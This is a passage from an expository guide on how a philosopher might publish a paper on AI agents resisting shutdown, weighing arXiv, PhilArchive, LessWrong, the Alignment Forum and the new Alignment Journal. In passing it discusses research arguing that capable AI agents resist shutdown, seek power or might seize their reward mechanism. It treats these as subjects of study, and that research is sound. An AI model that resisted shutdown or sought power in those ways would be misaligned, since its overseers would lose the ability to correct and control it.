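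A philosopher posting to arXiv for the first time may also need an endorser. Before 21 January 2026, first-time submitters needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institution. They now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The endorser vouches that the paper belongs in the section and doesn't have to check that it is correct. Philosophers with colleagues in computer science can easily find an endorser, but those without would have to write to a stranger whose work they cite.

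#### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, people could write papers only so fast, so moderators had to restrain only a few of them.

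The limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having co-authors take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the limit, because the amount of science that enters the record each month will now depend on how much time volunteers have. She also points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit of two.

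The limit will hardly affect an author with one paper. If moderators reject the shutdown paper in January, she can try once more that month. She may benefit from the limit, since the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault that the volume of weak papers was delaying good ones by days or weeks. She can replace her preprint with corrected versions, which arXiv restricts to one a week only after the fifth version. But she can't normally withdraw the paper from the public record, so if a reader finds a flaw in the argument in February, the January version stays online with her name on it.

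The penalty for careless use of AI is now heavier. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. An author who uses a model to format her bibliography should check every entry.

### Philosophy archives and other places

Philosophers have two archives of their own. PhilArchive covers the whole subject, and PhilSci-Archive, at the University of Pittsburgh, covers philosophy of science. Authors use the second for papers in leading journals. PhilSci-Archive's *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (2025) page includes *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, by Marcus Arvan, Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen. (Being in the archive doesn't show that a paper was there before review, because authors also deposit accepted papers.)

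PhilArchive is the safer choice for the shutdown paper, because its author doesn't have to persuade anyone there that a paper about AI agents is philosophy of science. But machine learning researchers are much less likely to look there. If arXiv accepts the paper, she should probably post it in both places.

SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, is no longer an alternative for most philosophers because it stopped taking work in the arts and humanities in September 2025, according to its *Moderation Policy*. Two months later it also paused submissions about AI, including theories about AI's future, for about three months, as its director explained in a post relayed by Price (2026). University repositories are less restrictive. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit the position papers that arXiv now refuses, and gives each one a permanent identifier. Authors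 without such a repository can use their own websites.

### How often referees find a preprint

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed reviewers at two double-anonymous conferences in 2021, ICML and the smaller EC (economics and computation). After the first reviews were in, they asked reviewers anonymously whether they had searched online for any of their assigned papers, not counting papers they came across by accident. At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said they had, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC.

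Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to reply, so the true share of reviewers who searched could be higher. But the question was about any assigned paper, and the average ICML reviewer had about four. If reviewers decided separately for each paper, a chance of about 11% per paper would produce the 36%. If each reviewer searched for all their papers or none, the chance for a single paper would be 36%. The true chance is probably between the two.

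Other reviewers don't need to search because they have already seen the paper. When an ICML paper had an arXiv preprint, its assigned reviewers had already seen it 8.4% of the time. The figure was 20.5% at EC, where Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers about papers in their area that they were not reviewing. They suggest that EC's figure is higher because its community is smaller and more closely connected.

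The philosophers who work on shutdown are also a small community, so EC is probably a better guide than ICML for a journal submission. If each of two referees has a 20.5% chance of having seen the preprint, as at EC, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them has. With three reviewers at ICML's rate, the chance is 23%. Some of those who saw the preprint will have forgotten the author's name or never noticed it.

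Preprints from prestigious institutions are slightly better known. At ICML, reviewers had seen 10.9% of preprints with an author from a top-ten institution and 7.2% of the others. The difference at EC was about the same size but not statistically significant. A little-known author therefore loses slightly less anonymity by posting a preprint, but also gains fewer readers.

### Whether early posting changes the decision

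Elazar and colleagues looked at ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. They matched each of 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before the reviewing deadline with one that wasn't. The papers in each pair were similar in 18 respects, including topic, length, the authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions. ICLR accepted the early-posted papers about 10 percentage points more often.

That doesn't show that posting helped, because authors may post their best work early. The early-posted papers went on to receive about twice as many citations as their matches within three years of first appearing, which suggests that many of them really were better or more interesting. Elazar and colleagues therefore used later citations to remove the effect of quality:

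effect of posting ≈ gap in acceptance rates − gap in the share of highly cited papers

Suppose papers posted early as preprints are 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted at ICLR and 8 points more likely to become highly cited. The method attributes 8 of the 10 points to quality and the other 2 to posting early. Elazar and colleagues tried nine definitions of "highly cited", varying the number of years and the threshold. The estimated effect was below 4 points in seven of the nine, and in four it was not statistically significant. With the definition they considered among the strongest, the top 10% after three years, the estimate was 2.2 points.

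The method assumes that early posting doesn't itself increase citations. It counts citations from the day each paper first appeared, so that early papers don't get extra time. But a preprint may still attract citations by being the first to present an idea, in which case the formula subtracts too much and understates the effect of posting. The true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points, and nearer the lower end.

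In this study, the benefit of posting a preprint did not differ significantly between prominent and less prominent authors. Before the adjustment for quality, one set of estimates put the benefit at 2.4 points for authors from top-ten institutions and about 12 points for everybody else. This is the opposite of what critics of preprints fear, but the uncertainty was so large that even this ten-point difference could be due to chance.

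By contrast, the 2026 studies of ICLR found a gap of about three points in favour of top institutions among borderline papers with preprints. The two sets of results are compatible, since a study that can't detect a ten-point difference can't rule out a three-point one, and an effect on borderline papers would shrink when averaged over all papers. On present evidence, a preprint probably gives prestigious authors a small extra advantage in close decisions. Nobody has run a randomised trial, which Elazar and colleagues would like to see, and all of these studies are about machine learning papers.

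### Using a different title

BJPS suggests that authors with a preprint give their submission a different title and paraphrase the abstract. Rastogi and colleagues think conferences could require this. The changes take about an hour. A referee who searches the web for the submission's title is then less likely to find the preprint, and one who does find it might not be sure that it is the same paper.

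The shutdown paper could be called "Why Capable Agents Resist Shutdown" on PhilArchive and "Preference and Interruption in Artificial Agents" at BJPS. The preprint should have the clearer title because that version needs to attract readers. If the journal accepts the paper, the author can add a note to the preprint with the published title, so people don't cite the two as separate works.

A referee who looks for recent work on Thornley's theorem will find the preprint whatever its title, and may do so innocently while checking whether the paper is original. Retitling also doesn't help if the referee has already read the preprint. Venues could reduce deliberate searching more directly by telling referees not to do it, but neither ICML nor EC had a clearly stated rule on this in 2021.

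### When to post

The author doesn't have to post on the day she finishes. This table uses the earlier timetable for journals A, B and C.

| When she posts the preprint | Days of readership before publication | Referees who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027, when she finishes the paper | 445 | All of them |
| About 17 February, once journal B has found its referees | 401 | B's, if they search while writing their reports, and all of C's |
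| 15 June, when journal C asks for major revisions | 283 | Only those who read C's revised versions |
| 24 December, when journal C accepts it | 91 | None |

If the journal works like BJPS, an author can tell when the February date has arrived. The online system lists a paper as "awaiting referee assignment" until the journal has all its referees, and then as "awaiting referee scores". Waiting until then to post avoids slowing journal B's search for referees, but it doesn't help with journal C's search. The BJPS rule mentions only papers made public before submission, so before submitting she should check that posting later is acceptable.

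The June date is a good compromise. By then, two referees at journal C have judged the argument while no preprint was online, and people can still read the paper for more than nine months before publication. The risk is that no journal asks for revisions, or that one does so only after four or five attempts. An author who chooses this option should set a date, perhaps six months after finishing, by which she will post the paper even if no journal has asked for revisions.

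The choice is simpler at a conference because the wait is shorter. An author who submits to ICML in January and posts only after the decision on 3 May loses 119 days of readership, and a position paper couldn't go on arXiv before the decision anyway.

### An unknown author and a known one

The finance experiment with a Nobel laureate gives a rough upper limit on how much a preprint could affect the shutdown paper at a journal. This limit assumes that 36% of referees learn the author's name from the preprint and then react as strongly as the referees in that experiment. It also assumes, as before, that one recommendation to reject rules out a revision.

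| | Chance that a referee recommends rejection | Chance of an invitation to revise |
|---|---|---|
| No preprint | 48% | 27% |
| Preprint by an unknown author | 54% | 21% |
| Preprint by a famous author | 39% | 37% |

For the unknown author, the drop from 27% to 21% means about one more refereed attempt on average, or eleven weeks at BJPS's speed. That delay is much shorter than the 445 days of readership she gains, and it is probably an overestimate, because an ordinary unknown author would lose less than the experiment suggests. The ICLR data also show no sign that preprints hurt lesser-known authors overall.

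But the readership may be worth less to her than the number of days suggests. A preprint by an unknown author can get only a handful of downloads in a year on PhilArchive. To get useful objections, she will probably have to send it to people who work on shutdown, who are also the people a journal would ask to referee it. An editor who wants referees unfamiliar with the author then has fewer to choose from.

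An author should still post early in most cases, under a different title, and send the paper to a few people whose criticism she wants. The main exception is an author who is about to apply for jobs and needs an acceptance more than she needs readers. That author would do better to wait to post until a journal asks for revisions.

A well-known author has less reason to wait. People will read her preprint as soon as it appears, and her name will probably help her with any referee who learns it. Posting on the first day is clearly in her interest, unless she wants to know how referees judge the argument without knowing who wrote it. In that case she can hold the preprint back until the first reports arrive, which takes less than three months at a journal as fast as BJPS.

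## Posting the argument on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong

An author can post the shutdown paper on LessWrong and have readers the same day. Useful objections may follow within the week, but nobody has agreed to provide them, and many posts get no comments. LessWrong also holds a yearly vote on older posts, but the paper would come up for that vote more than ten months after the journals in the earlier example had published it.

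### How a post gets onto each site

Anyone can open a LessWrong account and submit a post. LessWrong says that established users' posts go live immediately, but administrators read a newcomer's first post before it appears. The moderators compare that post to a job application, and LessWrong advises new users to read for a while before writing. A philosopher without an account should probably allow a day or two for a first post to appear.

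She can also submit the paper directly to the Alignment Forum, which promises non-members a decision within three days and at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection. If she submits on 4 January 2027, she should hear by 7 January. The post is public on LessWrong while she waits.

If a member of the AI Alignment Forum promotes a LessWrong post there, its author can join the Forum's discussion of it without becoming a member. The Forum usually offers full membership only after several members have been excited by somebody's work, and a job in alignment isn't enough. One of the organisers explained in the discussion *The alignment forum should have more transparent membership* that they don't answer applications but consult them when they next send out invitations.

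Readers vote posts up or down, and the total is the post's *karma*. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write, and their own votes count for more as their karma grows. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote counts for one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000, and strong votes count for more. High karma keeps a post on the front page for longer, which brings it more readers and more votes. The moderators also curate some posts, featuring them with a notice about why they are worth reading.

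Alignment Forum posts appear automatically on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate karma totals, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. A paper on both sites therefore has one score that includes votes from the general readership and another from the Forum alone.

Neither site requires a legal name. Some users write under their own, and others use a handle such as Raemon or TurnTrout. Many handles belong to people whose real names are widely known. For example, TurnTrout is Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes conference papers under his real name.

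### Rules on AI-written text

LessWrong tightened its rules on AI-written text in March 2026. Authors must now put any passage that a language model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block, even if they edited it afterwards. They can still use a model for research or light editing. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, and this now applies to established users as well as newcomers. First-time writers may not include any AI text, according to LessWrong.

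The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as a statement of what its author believes. If somebody asks an author why she is so confident of a premise, she shouldn't have to answer that she didn't write the sentence and doesn't really believe it. The NeurIPS chairs similarly worried that text could drift from what its authors meant.

Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, objected that the new rule would make him label popular posts as something readers should skip, because he dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them up and edits the result. The moderators replied that the posts he had in mind scored 0.0 on their detector and were fine. The written rule seems stricter than the practice, at least for respected authors. A philosopher posting for the first time may not get the same leniency.

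### The first week

The number of comments varies widely. LessWrong (2025) lists eight posts from 19 December 2025, seven of which had no comments a few days later. One of the seven was a nine-minute read responding to research on whether AI systems can observe their own internal states, roughly the kind of thing a philosopher might write. The eighth, by the well-known blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, had 16 comments.

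An update to a much-discussed forecasting model, posted on LessWrong on 31 December 2025, received 147 points and 34 comments. A small study of why language models break off conversations, posted about an hour earlier, received 8 points and no comments. Both were posted during the holidays, so they may have received less attention than usual. By its third anniversary in 2021, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of about 4.5 comments per post, though many posts may have had none.

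When a journal sends the shutdown paper out for review, two referees agree to read it closely, even if the author is unknown. On a forum, she has to attract readers herself, so it would help to send the link to a few people who work on shutdown, as with a preprint.

### One post and its corrections

In July 2022 Turner posted *Reward is not the optimization target*, about reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI system by giving it a numerical reward when it does well. Turner argued that reward mainly makes the system more likely to repeat certain actions in certain situations. A robot that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about binned rubbish. If it does, it has no particular reason to want the button that delivers its reward. Many people had assumed that a very capable system trained this way would end up wanting reward, and might seize that button.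 Turner's conceptual alignment argument has a model-dependent premise, since it depends on how developers train their systems.

By 31 July people were citing the post in other discussions. In the comments, one critic argued that if a system understands the world well, "do whatever I expect to be rewarded" will earn more reward than "try to finish the task", so training should favour the first. A co-author of an earlier paper thought that paper already contained the basic point. Another reader said the post sounded like a confident claim about every kind of reinforcement learning, and that the methods are too diverse for such a claim. Together, these readers did most of what two good referees would do, and Turner answered several of them in public.

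He added a correction on 15 November 2022. The original post had described reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it, and he wrote that this isn't true in general and that he had rewritten the passages. On 18 September 2023 he added a note at the top restricting the post to one family of training methods. The third reader had asked for something similar, but the note doesn't mention that comment, so he may have added it for another reason. A later commenter argued that even the restricted claim fails, because a simple training method can produce a system that plans internally.

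The first correction took about three and a half months. A journal author in the same position would normally have to publish a separate correction or a new paper, which many readers of the original would never see. The post also has an automatic list of later posts and comments that link to it. The list runs from 2022 to July 2026 and includes a rebuttal, "Reward IS the Optimization Target", with a score of −2. A reader who went only by the votes would probably skip it.

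The drawback is that readers can't be sure which version a critic was discussing. One early comment quotes Turner as writing "there's only an inner alignment problem". The current text has "there's only one question" instead, and neither dated note mentions the change. Another copy of the essay includes Turner's 2025 admission that he hadn't understood how a language model's earlier training could affect his argument, but the LessWrong copy doesn't. Anyone who cites a post should give the date they read it and save a copy.

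### The yearly Review

LessWrong has a slower system, the Annual Review, for deciding which posts deserved the attention they got. LessWrong describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It is meant to reassess a year's posts after the excitement has faded and their flaws have had time to surface.

The Review has three stages. For about two weeks, users cast preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes go forward. The next month is for written reviews. Posts with at least one review then enter a final vote, which lasts another two weeks. Strong votes cost disproportionately more than weak ones:

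cost of a vote of strength *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points

Votes of strength 1, 4 and 9 cost 1, 10 and 45 points. Each voter has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of strength 9. The Review of posts from 2024 opened on 1 December 2025, and the moderators announced the results on 7 February 2026. The counts below come from LessWrong's *Voting results for the 2024 review*.

| Posts from 2024 | Number | Share |
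|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| Reviewed at least once, with a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Selected for "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 1.0% |

Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, took first place and had six posts in the top 50, so philosophical writing can do well. The top 50 are about 1% of the 4,826 posts, but that figure isn't comparable with a journal's acceptance rate because the posts include announcements, diaries and other things nobody would send to a journal.

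Some users doubt that the Review catches mistakes. Under its launch announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, one reader complained that it is a search for the best posts, with no attempt to refute popular ones, and suggested a second vote for the worst. Another pointed out that critics have a reason not to write the first review of a bad post, because that review would put the post into the final vote. The organisers display well-received critical reviews alongside winning posts, so later readers can at least see the criticism.

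The Review can also prompt an author to fix a post. On 5 December 2019, Turner posted an argument, closely related to the shutdown paper, that for most goals an agent might have, the best strategy involves gaining power, for instance by staying switched on. In his *2019 Review Rewrite*, dated 23 December 2020, he reported that he had completely rewritten the post. A relationship he had relied on "just isn't true in general", so he replaced it with conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be the best strategy. On 16 May 2023, he added a note to the post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice.) He still thought the post's narrow technical claims were correct but described it as "practically irrelevant to alignment". Journals ordinarily give authors no way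 to put such a warning at the top of their own articles.

*Reward is not the optimization target* also did well in its Review, ranking fifth among 339 nominated posts after the first round of voting (RobertM 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*). That was 17 months after Turner posted it. In a retrospective, Turner called it the most important post he wrote in 2022 and regretted using so much in-group terminology.

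Since each Review covers the previous calendar year, a post's result arrives between 13 and 25 months after posting. The shutdown paper would have nearly the longest wait. If its author posts it on 4 January 2027 and LessWrong keeps to its latest calendar, the result will arrive in early February 2029, after about 765 days, compared with 445 days for the journal example.

### The argument for publishing first

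Journals filter papers before publishing them. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose argument Downes summarises, thinks this made sense when printing was expensive, but that online authors should publish first and let readers filter. Heesen and Bright had argued in 2021 for abolishing peer review before publication, and treated its effect on sorting good papers from bad as neutral.

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that sorting would improve if journals left it to a public archive where anyone can review any paper. They think more people would review each paper, and that larger groups make better judgements. Their own paper shows how publishing first can make work available sooner. They posted a preprint in 2019, *BJPS* accepted the paper in January 2022, and the final version came out in April 2025.

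Arvan and colleagues expect more reviews per paper because reports from journals that rejected the paper would no longer be discarded. If all reports on the shutdown paper were public, readers would have journal B's two reports as well as journal C's, with no extra reviewing. Arvan and colleagues admit that a report may no longer apply once the paper is revised.

The second step relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose a paper is either good or not, each judge is right with probability 0.6, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

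0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With 25 judges, adding the chances that exactly 13, 14, and so on up to 25 of them are right gives 0.846. The other rows of this table use the same method.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.154 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.846 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.997 |

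Arvan and colleagues prove similar results for the scores and reasons that real reviewers give along with their verdicts. If reviewers' scores for a paper have variance σ², the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*, so readers are less likely to rank two papers in the wrong order as *n* grows.

One objection is that editors choose better judges. This could matter a lot, since the table shows that three referees who are each right 75% of the time do about as well as 25 readers who are each right 60% of the time. Arvan and colleagues answer that referees agree with each other too little to be very accurate. They also cite a study that resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them. Nine went undetected, and the journals rejected eight of those. Arvan and colleagues concede that their main argument would fail if journal referees were clearly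 better, though readers could still benefit from extra reviews by giving more weight to the better reviewers.

The shutdown paper's two premises probably suit different reviewers. Checking whether a theorem applies to real agents takes training in decision theory, and a few good referees may well do this better than a crowd of forum readers. But many LessWrong readers work with current models every day, and they are more likely than a philosophy referee to know that a shutdown experiment has another explanation.

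### Why a forum's crowd is smaller than it looks

The calculation for 25 judges assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Readers of the Alignment Forum have often read the same introductory posts, worked at the same few organisations and picked up the same assumptions. If any two readers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* scores is only as reliable as this many independent ones:

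effective number of readers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.2, 25 readers are equivalent to 4.3 independent readers, and adding more readers can never raise that number above five. Nobody has measured the correlation on either site, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

Visible scores probably make votes more correlated. Readers see a post's score before voting, and some openly vote to move it towards the total they think the post deserves. One user described strongly downvoting a post that he would have upvoted if its score had been lower. Voting this way may produce a sensible total, but the votes are no longer independent judgements. Votes from high-karma users also count for more, which helps if those users are better judges but otherwise further reduces the effective number of voters.

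Arvan and colleagues reply that seeing other people's opinions needn't ruin a crowd's judgement. In studies where academics predicted which experiments would replicate, prediction markets did at least as well as private surveys, even though traders can see what others think. But a trader makes money by betting against a mistaken crowd, while a LessWrong user who disagrees with one may lose karma and gain nothing.

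They also suggest publishing an expert score next to the general one, so that readers would know to look more closely when there is a gap between the two. LessWrong and the Forum come close to this with their separate karma totals. Neither total directly measures whether an argument is sound, though, because people also upvote posts for being useful, clear or fun to read.

A larger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong verdict if most of its members lean towards it. *Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller 2025) models a field whose established members favour work consistent with their own. As the jury grows, the chance that it approves a revolutionary idea falls towards zero. In the first row of the table, the chance of a correct verdict likewise falls from 0.352 with three judges to 0.154 with 25. A philosopher who thinks the idea of shutdown resistance is confused might therefore get a fairer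 hearing from two referees in another field than from the Forum.

Most posts probably suffer more from a lack of readers than from readers' shared opinions. A post with no comments has effectively gone unreviewed, and its author can't tell whether readers found it convincing, obvious or too long. Arvan and colleagues accept that their own theorems would favour journals if open review produced fewer reviews per paper. Judging by those two December days, a popular post gets far more scrutiny than a journal submission, but a typical post by an unknown author gets less.

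### Prior publication, credit and anonymity

A forum post isn't an archival publication, so it normally shouldn't stop the author from submitting the paper to BJPS, NeurIPS or a similar venue. Turner's theorems on power-seeking appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, two years after his forum post. But a journal's rules may not mention forums, so an author who has posted the complete text should ask the journal's office before submitting.

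The post itself will earn her little credit with a philosophy department. Arvan and colleagues note that universities partly base hiring and promotion on where people have published. A karma score is not an accepted entry on a CV. People at alignment organisations are more likely to have read the post and to know what it means for a post to be promoted to the Alignment Forum.

Posting under her own name affects anonymity much as a preprint does, but a referee who finds the discussion learns what other people thought of the argument as well as who wrote it. If a respected researcher has called the second premise hopeless in the top comment, the referee may find it hard to judge that premise independently.

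A pseudonym avoids part of this problem, because a referee who finds the post learns only the handle. The author can reveal that the account is hers once a journal accepts the paper. Until then, a new handle will attract fewer readers than a known name, and a referee might suspect her of plagiarising a stranger's post. She should tell the journal's office about the account when she submits, so that staff can clear up any accusation without giving her name to the referees or the deciding editors.

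## New venues that try to combine speed with refereeing

Several new venues try to combine a forum's speed with a journal's refereeing. The most ambitious is the Alignment Journal, which its organisers called Alignment while planning it. It opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but they had no results at launch.

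### What the organisers think is wrong elsewhere

The Alignment Journal criticizes all the existing ways to publish alignment research. In its view, traditional journals are slow and conservative, and their editors and referees often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in model capabilities and rely on a limited pool of hurried reviewers. Workshops filter papers poorly, cost money to attend and don't offer formal publication. Forums are fast, but few posts get deep scrutiny.

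This is a new venue's account of its competitors, but much of it fits the evidence on missing conference reviews and forum posts without comments. The complaint about philosophy journals is harder to assess, because *Philosophical Studies* published Thornley's paper.

The organisers chose a journal over a conference mainly because they want to publish all year. They also hope to recruit referees from neighbouring fields, so a conference's existing pool of reviewers is less useful to them.

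### From submission to referees

The Alignment Journal requires an author to post a preprint under her own name on arXiv, PhilPapers or one of three other servers before submitting. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses, which helps anyone whose paper arXiv would class as a position paper. A philosopher can use PhilPapers without needing an exception.

One of eight senior editors takes charge of each paper and usually recruits an action editor, who does roughly the job of a conference area chair. The editors judge whether the paper is correct, whether it adds to the understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They desk-reject papers that clearly fail.

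The journal then lists the remaining papers on its website, where researchers can nominate themselves or others as referees. Authors can also suggest referees, but editors typically invite at most one of those suggested. The organisers hope people who volunteer for a paper will read it more eagerly than people who agree as a favour. Referees can ask the author questions before they write their reports, so a simple misunderstanding needn't delay the review by a month.

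If a paper appears on the public list and the journal never publishes it, people can infer that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. An author who then submits it to BJPS is also less anonymous, since changing the title won't hide much from a referee who saw the abstract on the list and followed it to a preprint with the author's name on it.

### What AI might speed up

The Alignment Journal is building software to help editors find checkable mistakes before they send a paper out. It also uses language models to suggest referees. Referee suggestion is a sensible place to start, because 75% of editors in a survey the journal cites called finding willing referees the hardest part of their job, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of an editor's time.

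The journal may also buy specialised AI reports, at about $30 each, and show them to referees who have already filed their own. Referees who saw the AI report first might simply follow it.

An experiment at AAAI, a large AI conference, suggests how much time such reports could save. The organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review in under 24 hours, for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine aspects of quality, including detecting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI had changed their evaluation. Newer models may do better. An AI review of the shutdown paper might find a gap in the author's use of the theorem overnight, but the editors would still have to wait for somebody to judge whether the theorem matters for real agents.

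### Named authors and temporarily hidden referees

At the Alignment Journal, referees know who the author is, but the author doesn't know who they are during review. Under the plan it published before its launch, the journal names the referees by default once it accepts a paper, although editors can let them stay anonymous permanently in unusual cases. If the journal rejects the paper, the referees stay anonymous, and the author may publish the discussion.

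Even imperfect anonymity made a large difference in the *Functional Ecology* trial, so the Alignment Journal's organisers go too far in thinking that hiding authors' names "seems hopeless" now that preprints are common and language models can guess who wrote a paper. But hiding names would probably achieve less at a journal that requires a named preprint. The Alignment Journal has given up some protection for unknown authors so that papers reach readers sooner.

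The arrangement also gives referees a slight reason to be lenient. They get public credit only if the journal accepts the paper, and the journal plans to pay a bonus for an extra piece of writing that only accepted papers need.

### The reviewer abstract

That extra piece is the *reviewer abstract*, which the journal now calls a review summary. One referee writes a short guide for people deciding whether to read the paper, covering its strengths, its weaknesses and how it relates to earlier work. The journal publishes this guide beside the author's abstract. When the organisers of the ODYSSEY conference tried the idea in 2025, referees were told to aim for 150 to 500 words, avoid an overall verdict, and describe any weaknesses so that readers could judge them.

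One of the ODYSSEY papers was Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", about when an agent following a certain decision theory would want to modify itself. In the paper's abstract, Demski criticises earlier results for relying on strong assumptions. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Alexander Herrmann warns that Demski's theorems rely on strong assumptions too. Herrmann adds that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts. An ordinary journal would have kept these remarks in a confidential report.

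A similar note on the shutdown paper could say that the first premise applies a known theorem and the second depends on a disputed experiment. A hiring committee could learn more from the note than from acceptance alone.

An author who disagrees with the reviewer abstract can ask for changes, and she can withdraw the paper if the editors can't find wording that both sides accept. The organisers expected quarrels at ODYSSEY, but there were very few. Readers still learn nothing about the objections to a rejected paper unless its author releases the discussion.

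### Paying referees

The Alignment Journal expected to pay most referees between $500 and $2,000 per paper. It offered this formula as a possible starting point:

payment = base pay × 2 if the review is excellent + $100 for each week before the four-week deadline + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Base pay is $100 plus $20 per page, leaving out appendices, so it comes to $500 for a 20-page paper.

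| Review of a 20-page paper | Base pay | Extra for quality | Extra for speed | Reviewer abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, within three weeks | $500 | – | $100 | – | $600 |
| Standard, within one week | $500 | – | $300 | – | $800 |
| Excellent, after the full four weeks | $500 | $500 | – | – | $1,000 |
| Excellent, within two weeks, with the abstract | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |

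The formula rewards thoroughness much more than speed. A referee who spends three more weeks turning a standard review into an excellent one loses $300 of her speed bonus but gains $500. For a 40-page paper, she would gain $900 and still lose only $300. This is probably the right priority for conceptual work, where a hasty referee can easily miss a bad step, but it makes publication within a month less likely.

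The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. A small journal with donors can afford this. BJPS sends roughly 245 papers a year to referees, which would cost about $735,000 at the same rate.

Paying referees could also cause problems. Referees might dispute an editor's judgement that their work was merely standard, and editors might be generous to friends. People who now referee out of duty could start to treat it as badly paid consulting. Many government employees and foreign students can't accept payment at all. The journal intends to let referees send the money to a charity, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

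### The trial at ODYSSEY

ODYSSEY was the 2025 meeting in a conference series called ILIAD, the journal's sister project. Its organisers offered referees $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Papers had 2.5 reviews on average, at an average of $300 each, so the cost per paper was:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850

If every review was at least useful, an average of $300 means that the organisers rated about half of them excellent.

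ODYSSEY's referees delivered their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suspect that payment should depend on the whole exchange, including the replies. They acknowledge that the conference deadline may explain the prompt reports. ODYSSEY offered no extra payment for speed and had no comparison group of unpaid referees, so it can't show that money makes referees faster. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the referees.

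The trial gives some support to the reviewer abstract, since referees wrote useful ones and authors rarely objected. Slow replies could also be a problem for the journal, because it has no conference date to serve as a deadline.

### Could it publish in a month?

The figure of a month comes from Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors. He called it an ambitious goal that would need "several new tricks" and said the journal wouldn't be that fast at first.

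The referees' nominal deadline is four weeks, so a referee who reports on the last permitted day has already used up most of the month. Suppose instead that the editors take three days to read the shutdown paper and a week to find referees, who then report within two weeks. The author makes small changes in a week, and the journal publishes three days later:

3 + 7 + 14 + 7 + 3 = 34 days

Even if the referees took the full four weeks, the total would be 48 days, slightly less than BJPS takes on average just to get its second report.

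Both estimates assume that the paper needs only small changes. In the earlier timetable the author spent 90 days on major revisions, and paying referees would not shorten that. If she needed the same 90 days here, and the referees then took another two weeks to read the new version, the Alignment Journal would publish the paper after 131 days, on 15 May 2027. It would miss its target by three months but still publish the paper 230 days faster than journal C, which took 361 days from submission to publication.

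### How much philosophy it wants

Before the launch, a commenter asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear even to its author. Riedel was doubtful, partly because he thought the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He also thought it "a bit perilous" for a new technical journal to publish work with less objective standards, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on. But he saw no point in starting a journal that left out the work that mattered, and he suggested that supporters of philosophy compile a list of exemplary papers.

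The scope the Alignment Journal later announced includes decision theory, moral philosophy and even metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Its senior board includes at least one philosopher, Seth Lazar. The editors still want conceptual arguments to be "precise enough to be wrong", and they desk-reject position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now, the journal is also unlikely to review papers on the ethics and governance of AI. It is therefore open to philosophers with precise arguments, but probably not to the commenter's kind of philosophy.

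The shutdown paper has a fair chance of reaching referees. Its theorem fits the journal's scope, and the journal accepts experiments as support for a broader claim. The author should present the shutdown experiments as that kind of support, because the journal wants claims whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model. It desk-rejects studies that describe how models tend to behave without making a theoretical or conceptual advance.

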